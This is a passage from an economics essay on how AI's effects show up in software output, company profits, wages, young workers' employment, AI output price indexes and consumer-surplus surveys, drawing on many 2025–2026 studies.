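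Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort. With that elasticity, the formula Jones and Tonetti use for infinite software implies that even unlimited code would raise releases by only 26 percent if coding accounted for half the cost of a release and people did no more of their part of the work than before. The observed 30 percent would then already be at or beyond the limit, and further gains would have to come from the human half of the work.

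Developers may adopt an agent just as they begin an ambitious project, when they would have written more code anyway. That would exaggerate the agent's effect on commits, but it can't easily explain why releases rose so much less.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern inside companies. They used 300 million records of coding, project tracking and meetings at 718 firms to compare firms that had just adopted AI tools with those that adopted them at other times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output or employment. With agents, a delay arose in code review, where colleagues check changes before the firm accepts them. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers asked for corrections to a larger share of changes.

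The engineers who build AI may have seen larger productivity gains. Epoch AI examined 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public code for Codex, its programming agent, and had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The engineers completed work estimated at more than 24 hours on 8 percent of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

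*The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026) examines how much all this can move the national figures, for software engineering alone. A crude calculation shows that the effect depends heavily on which measure of output is used. If software is 2 percent of GDP, as Jones has it, and keeps that share, 180 percent more software would raise GDP by about 2.1 percent, but 30 percent more would raise it by only 0.5 percent. Over three years of adoption, the smaller gain is less than 0.2 points a year. The true effect could be smaller still if the extra apps find no users. It could be larger if firms use the extra code to improve products other than software, because GitHub releases would not capture those improvements.

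### Why the gains shrink on the way up

Earlier studies of AI at work mostly gave people a set task and compared those with AI to those without it. They found that customer-support agents and software developers got more done with AI, but the researchers had chosen tasks that suited it. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026) describes an experiment in which people had to choose for themselves. Otis and colleagues gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an AI business adviser in 2023. On average, the adviser made no difference to their businesses. Those who had been doing well raised their revenue by more than 15 percent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 percent worse, because they asked about harder, more open-ended problems where the advice was less useful. The AI available then was far weaker than today's, but workers still have to decide what to use it for.

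A large gain on one task can become a small gain for the economy, as in this hypothetical accounting firm. Drafting reports takes up a fifth of a 40-hour week, and AI halves the time a draft takes, so an accountant could save four hours a week. Staff use AI for only half of their drafts, which reduces the saving to two hours. They spend one of those hours, or 2.5 percent of the week, on extra drafts and use the other to polish old ones or go home on time. A senior partner must check every report and has time for only half of the extra ones, so output per worker rises by 1.25 percent. If firms like this one employ a third of the workforce and the others gain nothing, national productivity rises by about 0.4 percent.

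Some evidence supports each step in the example. Many firms use AI for only a few tasks, and Acemoglu's inputs to Hulten's rule imply that firms will profitably automate less than 5 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years. Saved time raises measured productivity only if firms produce more or pay for fewer hours. Bonney and colleagues found that only 2 percent of firms had cut jobs because of AI, so most of the saved time has to lead to extra output to raise measured productivity. Some of it may benefit workers instead. An accountant on a fixed salary who leaves work an hour early is better off, but measured productivity doesn't change if BLS still counts 40 hours.

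Work at an accounting firm waits for a partner's review much as code waits for code review. Imas makes the same point about developers, who can write code twice as fast but still have to wait for reviews and attend meetings. Firms can relieve this kind of bottleneck by hiring reviewers, accepting more risk or letting AI do the checking, but each option requires them to trust work that they now inspect.

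Because the steps multiply, modest progress at each one could produce a much larger total. Suppose staff used AI for three-quarters of their drafts instead of half, turned three-quarters of the saved time into extra drafts, and got three-quarters of those past the partner, while the share of workers at such firms rose by half. The national gain would grow from 0.4 to 2 percent, even if the AI did not improve. Spread over four years, the increase would add 0.4 percentage points to annual growth. With d = 1, economists would need about 25 years to confirm a rise of that size, but this one would last only four.

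## Company profits and workers' pay as signals

When AI saves an accounting firm an hour of work, the benefit can go to the firm's owners as profit, to its staff as higher pay, to its clients as lower fees, or to the company that sold the software. Earnings figures cover all of these except the lower fees. They can help show who is gaining from AI but are a poor guide to how large the gains are, although investors often use AI suppliers' profits to judge their size.

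### Profits from supplying AI

Nvidia, whose chips fill most AI data centres, has had the most striking corporate earnings. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts net income at $65.3 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, so Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of sales as profit.

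Most of this revenue comes from other technology companies' capital spending. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, attributes $60.1 billion to "hyperscale" customers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. In October 2026, Fortune reported plans for as much as $740 billion of such spending in 2026.

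AI developers' revenue has also grown extremely fast. But developers spend part of it on cloud services, and cloud companies buy chips, so adding up the revenue of developers, cloud companies and chipmakers counts some of the same money more than once.

Quarterly comparisons can mislead too. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, 12 percent more than in the quarter just ended. But the forecast quarter is a week longer, so average weekly revenue would rise only 4 percent. Revenue had grown 20 percent in the quarter before. Companies often forecast cautiously, and Nvidia assumed no sales of data-centre processors to China, so the forecast is weak evidence of a slowdown.

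### Costs that appear years later

A company that buys a server spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the server, which accountants call depreciation. The seller records the whole sale at once. In an invented example, a cloud company pays $100 billion for chips that last five years and cost the chip maker $25 billion to produce. Nobody ever rents the chips.

| Effect on profit ($bn) | Year 1 | Each of years 2 to 5 | Five-year total |
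|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | +75 | 0 | +75 |
| Cloud company | −20 | −20 | −100 |
| Both together | +55 | −20 | −25 |

Combined profits rise by $55 billion in the first year, although the chips never produce anything useful. Over five years the two companies lose $25 billion, which is what the chips cost to make. Combined profits would keep rising as long as the cloud company bought 50 percent more chips each year. Rapid growth in capital spending therefore inflates the combined profits of the companies involved.

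Cash flow gives an earlier warning because it includes spending as soon as it happens. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their operations brought in.

AI developers' profits can understate their progress. US accounting rules generally require companies to record research as a cost immediately, whereas the national accounts treat it as investment. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion the next year. In the second year it also spends $4 billion on a better model, which earns $8 billion in the third year. That year it spends $16 billion on the next model. Each model earns twice what it cost, yet the company reports losses of $1 billion, $2 billion and $8 billion over the three years. If it then stopped developing models, its technology would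 stop improving, but it would report a profit of $32 billion in the fourth year.

### Savings that reach customers

Profits can also fail to reflect real gains because competition passes those gains on to customers. Suppose an accounting firm spends $900 to prepare a tax return and charges $1,000, and AI cuts the cost to $600. The first firm to use AI makes $400 on each return. Once competitors buy the same software, they undercut one another until the price is about $700. Clients then save about $300 a return, and the profit is back to about $100.

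Even a monopoly passes on some of its savings, as Syverson points out in his Economic Innovation Group essay. Suppose a monopolist can sell a − b·p returns at price p, and each costs c to prepare. Its profit is (p − c)(a − b·p), which is highest when

p = a/(2b) + c/2.

The price therefore falls by half of any reduction in cost, so clients would get $150 of the $300 saving on each return.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated how much innovators keep in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He used US data on profits and productivity from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations. By his estimates, they start with about 7 percent of the annual gain, and their profits then shrink by about 20 percent a year as competitors catch up. The benefit to everyone else lasts much longer. If the benefit lasts forever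 and r is the rate at which people discount the future, innovators' share of the total is

0.07 × r / (r + 0.2),

which is 2.2 percent when r is 9 percent.

Nordhaus's figure of 7 percent is an average across the whole economy, and applying it to AI suppliers gives implausible results. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit amounts to about $260 billion a year. If that were 7 percent of the current annual gains from AI, those gains would be about $3.7 trillion, more than a tenth of US GDP. Productivity data show no sign of gains that large. Nvidia probably keeps much more than 7 percent because it has few close competitors, and its customers are paying partly for benefits they expect in later years. Its profits cannot show how much AI is worth, because both its share of the gains and the accuracy of those expectations are unknown.

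There is much less evidence on profits at firms that use AI. Kikuchi's study of banks found lower returns after adoption, but the fall began too early to attribute to AI. EconoTimes reports that Torsten Slok of Apollo said the cost of tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge, was reducing profit margins at some US companies. If a firm with sales of $100 million and profits of $10 million spends $1 million on AI without cutting other costs or selling more, its profits fall by a tenth. But a firm could also report lower profits because it is paying to reorganise, or because competition has already forced it to pass its savings on to customers, so weak margins are not good evidence that AI is useless.

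### Why pay can rise where AI does little

Workers' pay has a similar problem, because the Baumol effect can raise wages as much for people whose work AI barely touches as for those who use it all day. In Coey's economy of houses and code, suppose a worker can build one house or write one program a year, and workers move freely between the two jobs, so both pay the same wage, w.

If programmers become A times as productive, a house still costs w, but a program costs only w/A. People want houses and programs in equal numbers, and a worker can afford

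w / (w + w/A) = A / (A + 1)

of each. When A rises from 1 to 10, that increases from 0.5 to 0.91. Builders' real pay goes up 82 percent although they build no faster than before, and programmers' pay rises by exactly the same amount.

An economist who compared the two groups would find no difference and might conclude that the technology had not raised pay. Average real pay would show the size of the gain if the price index reflected the fall in the price of code, but it would not show where the gain came from.

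Workers can't easily change jobs, so pay and employment may fall for a while in the occupations that AI affects most. Syverson notes that doubling productivity wouldn't halve the number of jobs, because lower prices would bring in more customers. Whether jobs in an affected occupation rise or fall depends on how strongly demand responds. Measuring AI's effect on pay and jobs therefore calls for data on individual workers.

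### Danish workers with and without chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who didn't. Their late 2024 survey with Statistics Denmark drew answers from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. It covered 11 occupations in which chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, software development and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation, then compared how the two groups' pay changed after ChatGPT's release.

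They found no difference in earnings, and their estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT appeared. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily or reported large benefits. Most users (85 percent) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

The 2 percent limit in the 2026 version of the study allows for a fairly large effect on earnings. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), reported average time savings of 3 percent and ruled out effects on earnings above 1 percent. If the time saved raised output by 3 percent, workers could have received at most a third of the gain under the earlier limit, and up to two-thirds under the later one.

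Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other employed workers, but too few switched to raise the average for all users. People already looking for a better job may have been more eager to try new tools.

The main weakness of this comparison is that users and non-users work in the same labour market. If employers pay the going rate for an accountant, two accountants may earn the same whether or not they use AI. AI could raise or lower the going rate for everyone, and the study would still find no difference between users and non-users. The pay data also end in December 2024, before AI agents could reliably finish long pieces of work. The study had company accounts only up to 2022, so it could not test whether employers had kept the gains as profit.

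Employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has also fallen in Denmark. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, so AI adoption by Danish employers is an unlikely cause.

### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies employing more than 26 million Americans, to follow a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month. The researchers divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks a language model could speed up or do.

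Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

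Without adjusting for events at each firm, the gap was 15 percent in the data for July 2025 and has widened by about four points since then. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13 percent, but that figure included the adjustment, so it is not directly comparable.

Higher interest rates, the end of a pandemic hiring boom and the spread of remote work could all have hurt the same young workers. The researchers tested several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

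| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but education explains about half of it, and the gap that remains after all three adjustments could be due to chance. The effects of AI and education are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the group least exposed to AI. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted gap is more accurate.

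The pandemic also makes the trend harder to interpret. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain. The other 17 came after late 2022 and left the most exposed occupations well below their earlier relative position, which a simple return to normal would not explain.

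The strongest evidence that AI reduced employment is that employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this use with records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude. An increase of one standard deviation in such use was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth among the youngest workers, and with smaller reductions in each older group. Interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce this pattern.

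The gap is much smaller in national data. In the ADP payroll sample, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The ADP sample contains unusually many large firms and exposed occupations, so 19 percent is probably too high for the whole country. The researchers describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI has caused.

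Even if the estimated effect is accurate, it is small relative to total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups. The missing jobs therefore amount to at most slightly more than 1 percent of the sample's employment. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent over the same period, so someone looking only at the total would have seen nothing unusual.

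### Three studies that disagree about pay

The payroll records show almost no difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. A fall in junior hiring can also raise average pay, because the remaining workers are more experienced. The researchers therefore looked at new hires separately and found no clear relationship between starting pay and exposure for young workers.

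*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds a large effect on new graduates' earnings. Those with the degrees most exposed to AI had initial employment about 5 percentage points lower and earnings about 13 percent lower. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who works in a shop instead of becoming a junior analyst earns less even if neither job's pay changes.

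In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) find nearly the reverse of the payroll study. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent fall in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people used Claude heavily. They conclude that firms are keeping the gains by holding down pay. They estimate a total loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Since $4,800 is 6.7 percent of a $72,000 salary, the result seems to mean that pay itself, rather than its growth, is 6.7 percent lower than it would otherwise have been.

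AI probably doesn't explain all of this. The estimated fall was 24.3 percent for service workers and 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on top earners. Losses of that size would be surprising so soon after the technology arrived. Low-paid Americans also had unusually large raises during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, and the end of those raises could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Edlich and Slok track average pay in whole occupations, so changes in who holds the jobs could also affect their results.

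### The 1.5 million missing office jobs

The largest number in this debate comes from *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, which the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs and would have 33.4 million if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

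Jobs that have disappeared since April 2023 therefore make up less than half of the shortfall. The other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added if the old trend had continued. But if trend growth in white-collar employment were just 0.3 percentage points a year lower than before, perhaps because the population is ageing, the shortfall would be nearly half as large.

The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring, which agrees with the payroll study. It cautions that AI may not explain all of it, since higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring could also have contributed. As a more specific sign of AI's influence, the report notes that in industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of advertised vacancies was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share hardly changed across the economy. That fall is too small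 to account for most of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

Output has kept growing in the sectors that employ most office workers. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) says that finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services produce over 40 percent of US GDP and have been losing jobs since late 2022. The 40 percent appears to include real estate, which employs few people relative to its output because much of that output is the rental value of people's own homes. Growth in that rental value is not evidence that office workers have become more productive.

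The Burning Glass Institute attributes these sectors' job losses to firms correcting pandemic-era overhiring, streamlining operations and automating more work, partly with AI. Carollo and colleagues concluded in mid-2026 that AI was having some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and that most of the change was probably still to come.

### Who gets the gains

Pay and productivity together show how workers and owners divide income. If one price index is used for both,

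growth in real hourly pay ≈ growth in labour productivity + growth in labour's share of income.

If labour receives 60 percent of income, productivity grows 2 percent and real pay doesn't change, labour's share falls to 58.8 percent and owners receive the whole productivity gain. Labour's share would fall by the same amount if real pay fell 2 percent with no productivity gain at all. Separate evidence on productivity is therefore needed to tell which of these has happened when labour's share falls or profits rise.

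In 2026 US productivity grew about 2 percent while wages failed to keep up with inflation, which suggests that labour's share of income was falling. The evidence is imperfect because consumer prices can rise faster than the prices of what businesses produce, so wages can fall behind inflation even if labour's share is steady. A falling share also wouldn't show that AI was the cause, since weak hiring reduces workers' bargaining power whatever the reason.

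Detailed employment records can show harm to particular groups, such as young people in occupations exposed to AI, long before it could affect national totals, but they are less useful for measuring gains. In the tax-return example, accountants' hourly pay and the firm's profit on each return could both stay the same while clients saved $300. The gain would appear in the statistics only if the price index for accounting services recorded the lower fee.

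## Estimating AI output and its value directly

GDP, profits and pay record AI only through its effects on other things. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) instead estimates how much AI the United States produces, starting from the electricity its data centres use. It finds that real AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Spending on AI computing grew by only about 145 percent a year, so most of the growth in real output comes from the paper's estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper.

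### From electricity to spending

A given type of chip draws a known amount of power, so a data centre's electricity use shows roughly how many hours its chips have run. Suppose a chip and its share of the cooling equipment draw one kilowatt. A data centre that uses 10 million kilowatt-hours in a day has run its chips for a total of 10 million hours. If such chips rent for $2 an hour, the day's computing is worth $20 million.

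Korinek and McKelvey made this calculation for the whole country, using projections of electricity use and estimates of which chips data centres contain. They express computing capacity as the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip.

| Year | Value of AI computing ($bn) | Computing (millions of H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 1.1 |
| 2024 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 219 | 10.7 |

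The value of computing rose about 2.4-fold a year. Its quantity rose faster, about 3.1-fold a year, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The method values computing at what it would cost to rent, so it includes chips that companies own and chips that run free chatbots. It assumes the rental price of each type of chip never changes. If rents fell as chips aged, the estimates overstate the growth in value.

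Korinek and McKelvey checked the result against worldwide chip sales, which imply that spending grew 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is fairly close to the US one. The worldwide and US figures for 2024 can both be right only if the US share of the world's AI computing fell by more than a third in one year.

### From spending to output

The next step is to remove price changes separately for training (developing models) and inference (running them for users). Nobody publishes how the country's computing is divided between the two, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split.

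For inference, they used prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They sorted models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracked the cheapest model in each tier from month to month. The price per token fell about 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens of the same quality a year later. But models' answers to benchmark questions were getting 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers (35 divided by 2.2). The price of an answer therefore fell 94 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey note that statistical agencies regard annual price falls of 20 to 30 percent as outliers.

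For training, they relied on research showing that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard falls by about two-thirds a year. Each unit of computing therefore accomplishes nearly three times as much as it did the year before. This gain multiplies the quantity of computing, not the spending on it. For 2024, the calculation is

inference: 2.45 × 15.9 ≈ 39-fold

training: 3.12 × 2.83 ≈ 8.8-fold

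total: (39 + 8.8) / 2 ≈ 24-fold, or growth of about 2,290 percent.

The plain average in the last line uses the old year's prices for both years' output. Using the new year's prices instead gives 14-fold growth. US statisticians would take the geometric mean of the two results, which is 18.5-fold. The assumed split affects the result about as much as the method of averaging does.

| Inference's share of spending | Plain average | Geometric mean |
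|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16-fold | 13-fold |
| 40% | 21-fold | 16-fold |
| 50% | 24-fold | 18.5-fold |
| 75% | 31-fold | 26-fold |

The limited evidence on individual companies is consistent with a roughly equal split. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference, after spending more on research in 2024. Press reports collected by Epoch AI imply that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion, or 40 percent of the total, on inference in 2025. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing probably goes to other users, whose split could be different.

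Korinek and McKelvey also combine a spending estimate based on suppliers' costs with an index based on the prices customers pay. This works only if AI companies' profit margins stay about the same. If companies cut their margins to win customers, prices would fall faster than costs, and the method would overstate the growth in output.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

The price index itself matters more than any of these adjustments. Other researchers who track the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score also find that it falls very rapidly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a 5- to 10-fold fall each year, and in September 2026 Epoch AI put the annual fall at 13-fold.

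*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) finds a much smaller fall. Zhu combined about 21,000 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from its results on many benchmarks, and calculated how the price of a given capability changed across all models on sale. Between January 2025 and July 2026 it fell about 40 percent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 percent. A "matched-model" index, which follows the posted price of each model, shows a fall of only 7 percent, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price. Zhu reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models to price software in the consumer price index.

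The last column of the table shows how much inference output would have grown in 2025 under each estimate, given the 2.4-fold rise in spending.

| Estimate | Annual fall in price | Growth in inference output |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and McKelvey | 94% | 39-fold |
| Epoch AI | 92% | 31-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | 80–90% | 12- to 24-fold |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | 40% | 4-fold |
| Zhu, matched models | 7% | 2.6-fold |

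Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each tier, while Zhu gives an expensive model that few people use the same weight as a popular cheap one. Zhu could weight by use for 56 models sold through OpenRouter in 2025. With that weighting, their quality-adjusted price fell about 95 percent a year, almost exactly Korinek and McKelvey's figure. That figure may be accurate for customers of a marketplace where switching models is easy. A firm that has signed a contract with one supplier probably saves less, although Zhu's list prices leave out private discounts.

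Half the fall in Zhu's main index happened in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered his data. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026, so projecting the 94 percent forward would be risky.

Benchmarks are a weak foundation for any of these indexes. Some models may have been trained on the test questions, which would inflate their scores. Zhu found signs of this in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but in one version of his estimate it cut the annual price fall from 59 to 32 percent. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

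The price of a finished task may also change differently from the price of a token, because newer models often write much more to reach an answer. Zhu could not establish any fall in the quality-adjusted price per task. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), by contrast, reports that the newer model Qwen3.5 did better on 690 office tasks than GPT-4, the best model of 2024, at about a hundredth of the cost, which is roughly a tenfold fall each year. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of 150 questions about electronic circuits, suggests one reason for such contradictions. The cost of reaching a given overall score fell sharply, but the median cost of a fully correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents with models from before 2026 to 3.9 cents with those released since July. Cheap models had learned to answer questions that only expensive ones could answer before, but answers to any one question had become longer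 and more expensive.

### An island that trades with everyone else

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure called AI GDP. They imagine that every data centre and AI laboratory sits on an island that exports AI services to the human economy and imports electricity and labour from it. New models count as investment, as they do in the official accounts. Chips also count as investment, but the island imports them, so buying them adds nothing to AI GDP.

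In 2025, the island produced $110 billion of training and $164 billion of services. The services figure is 1.5 times the assumed $110 billion cost of inference computing, to allow for AI companies' mark-up. Subtracting $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour leaves about $250 billion, close to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Official GDP already includes most of this as the value added of cloud companies and AI developers, but leaves out some items, such as free services. The new framework gathers it in one place, as a satellite account would.

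Real AI GDP grew about 27-fold in each of the two years, faster than AI production, because the island's output grew much faster than the electricity and labour it imported. In 2023 dollars, it rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $31 trillion in 2025, about as much as the entire US economy. Nobody would have bought $31 trillion of AI at 2023 prices, so the figure reflects only the compounding of the growth rates. Conversely, at 2025 prices, the island's 2023 AI output would be worth about $1.5 billion, less than the roughly $4 billion of electricity and labour it used, so its 2023 GDP would be negative. Chain-weighting avoids both extremes, but when prices move this fast, small changes in method produce very different growth rates.

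Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the measured quality gains had passed into final output, they would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. This estimate is also sensitive to the length of the links. A rough calculation with their output figures and annual links gives nearly the same result, but very short links reduce the additions to about 0.6 and 1.4 points, because AI was a smaller part of the economy while its price was still high.

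Korinek and McKelvey call the 2 and 4 points an upper bound. US productivity grew 2.2 percent in 2025, so if 4 points of AI gains had reached the official figures, productivity in the rest of the economy would have had to fall. Either the gains mostly stayed on the island, or the statistics missed them. Korinek and McKelvey favour the first explanation for now, and don't claim that AI is mismeasured enough to change headline growth much.

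### Whether more output means more value

Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, objects that this quality adjustment measures what producers can supply, not what buyers think the improvement is worth. Faster and more powerful AI may be very valuable up to a point and add little beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and usefulness is uncertain, and add that people often use powerful models for simple jobs.

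The index treats a dollar spent on AI today as worth 16 of last year's dollars. That would be true for a hospital that had 16 times as many clinical notes to draft. A hospital that had already drafted all its notes with last year's model would save money, but it would have no use for 16 times as many drafts. *Razavi-Bench* suggests how quickly extra spending can stop helping, since models can now answer nearly two-thirds of its questions reliably for about a cent each, and spending more helps only with the rest.

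The price of running a model is also only part of what a firm pays to use AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) distinguishes this price from the fixed cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems, which is hard to observe. If a firm spends $200,000 on integration and $10,000 on running the model, a 94 percent fall in the running cost reduces its total bill by less than 5 percent.

These objections weaken AI output as a measure of economic benefit, but it could be a useful measure of capacity. Korinek and McKelvey argue that capacity will matter more if AI begins to replace labour. Better computer chips made workers more productive, so what those workers could do limited the gains. Once AI can do a whole job, buyers will compare its price with a person's wage instead of with last year's AI. Prices might then fall more slowly, and growth in capacity would raise GDP more directly. By the weak-links argument,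 this would happen only as fast as AI took over the tasks that still limit production.

The index has a serious drawback even as a measure of capacity, because it can almost never show AI failing. If disappointed customers had halved their spending on inference in 2025, quality-adjusted output would still have risen eightfold.

Korinek also has a professional interest in the subject. Since May 5, 2026, he has led economic research on transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, as he and McKelvey disclose in their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026). The newsletter Import AI reports that he did most of the research before joining. The assumptions are published, so anyone who doubts them can substitute others, as in the tables above.

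### What people would accept to give up AI

Surveys like those of the GDP-B project (the B stands for benefits) can measure value without benchmarks. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools such as ChatGPT for one month in return for a payment. They offered each person one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share of people who refused each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average consumer surplus, meaning what the tools are worth to users beyond what they pay.

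| | July 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value per user per month | $98 | $124.50 | Slightly below March |
| Median value per user per month | $3.39 | $11.48 | |
| Users (millions) | 99 | 115 | More than in March |
| Total value per year ($bn) | 116 | 172 | 183 |

The July 2026 total comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which updates earlier estimates by the same team. One of those, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue for the main suppliers. Both surplus estimates include free use, which GDP largely leaves out.

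Half of users in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for less than $12, so a minority who value it highly account for most of the total. The total therefore depends heavily on the $500 ceiling, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues call conservative because 12 percent of respondents refused even the highest offer. The published average and median are enough to reconstruct the fitted curve. With a $1,000 ceiling, the average would have been about $200 and the total about $280 billion. With a $250 ceiling, the total would have been a little over $100 billion. Changing the ceiling this much affects the total more than a year of growth does.

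The answers are also hypothetical, since nobody in the survey had to give anything up. Respondents came from an online panel and may be keener on technology than other Americans, although the researchers reduced this problem by surveying only AI users and taking the number of users from a separate study. Some weaknesses lead to underestimates. Losing AI for a year might be more than twelve times as bad for people as losing it for a month, and respondents may not think of the AI built into search engines and customer service.

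Almost half of the respondents used AI for work, so adding the surplus to GDP would count part of the benefit twice. For example, an accountant might demand $200 to give up AI because it helps her finish more tax returns, but those returns are already in GDP.

Taken at face value, the surplus grew by $67 billion in the year to July 2026, and including all of it in US GDP would have added only about 0.2 percentage points to growth. In comparable figures from slides by Collis, Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 points a year between 2004 and 2017, and improvements in smartphones, such as better cameras, added 0.63. By this measure, AI is worth a good deal to American households but had less effect on growth than the smartphone. The survey doesn't cover what firms gain, so it can't show whether AI's effects on business are larger.

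Between March and July 2026, the average value per user fell slightly, even though the models improved. Users may have reached the point that Taylor describes, where a better model adds little to what they already do with AI. But only about 270 people saw each offer in March, too few to reliably detect a small change.

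## Proposed indicators of AI's economic effect

GDP, company profits and surveys of users each miss part of what AI does, so economists, statistical agencies and AI companies have proposed other indicators. To judge an indicator, it helps to know what it measures, how early it would change if AI began to transform the economy, how it responds when AI improves some work much faster than the rest, and who controls the data. Control matters because AI companies hold much of the best data and have a financial interest in what it shows.

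### AI satellite accounts

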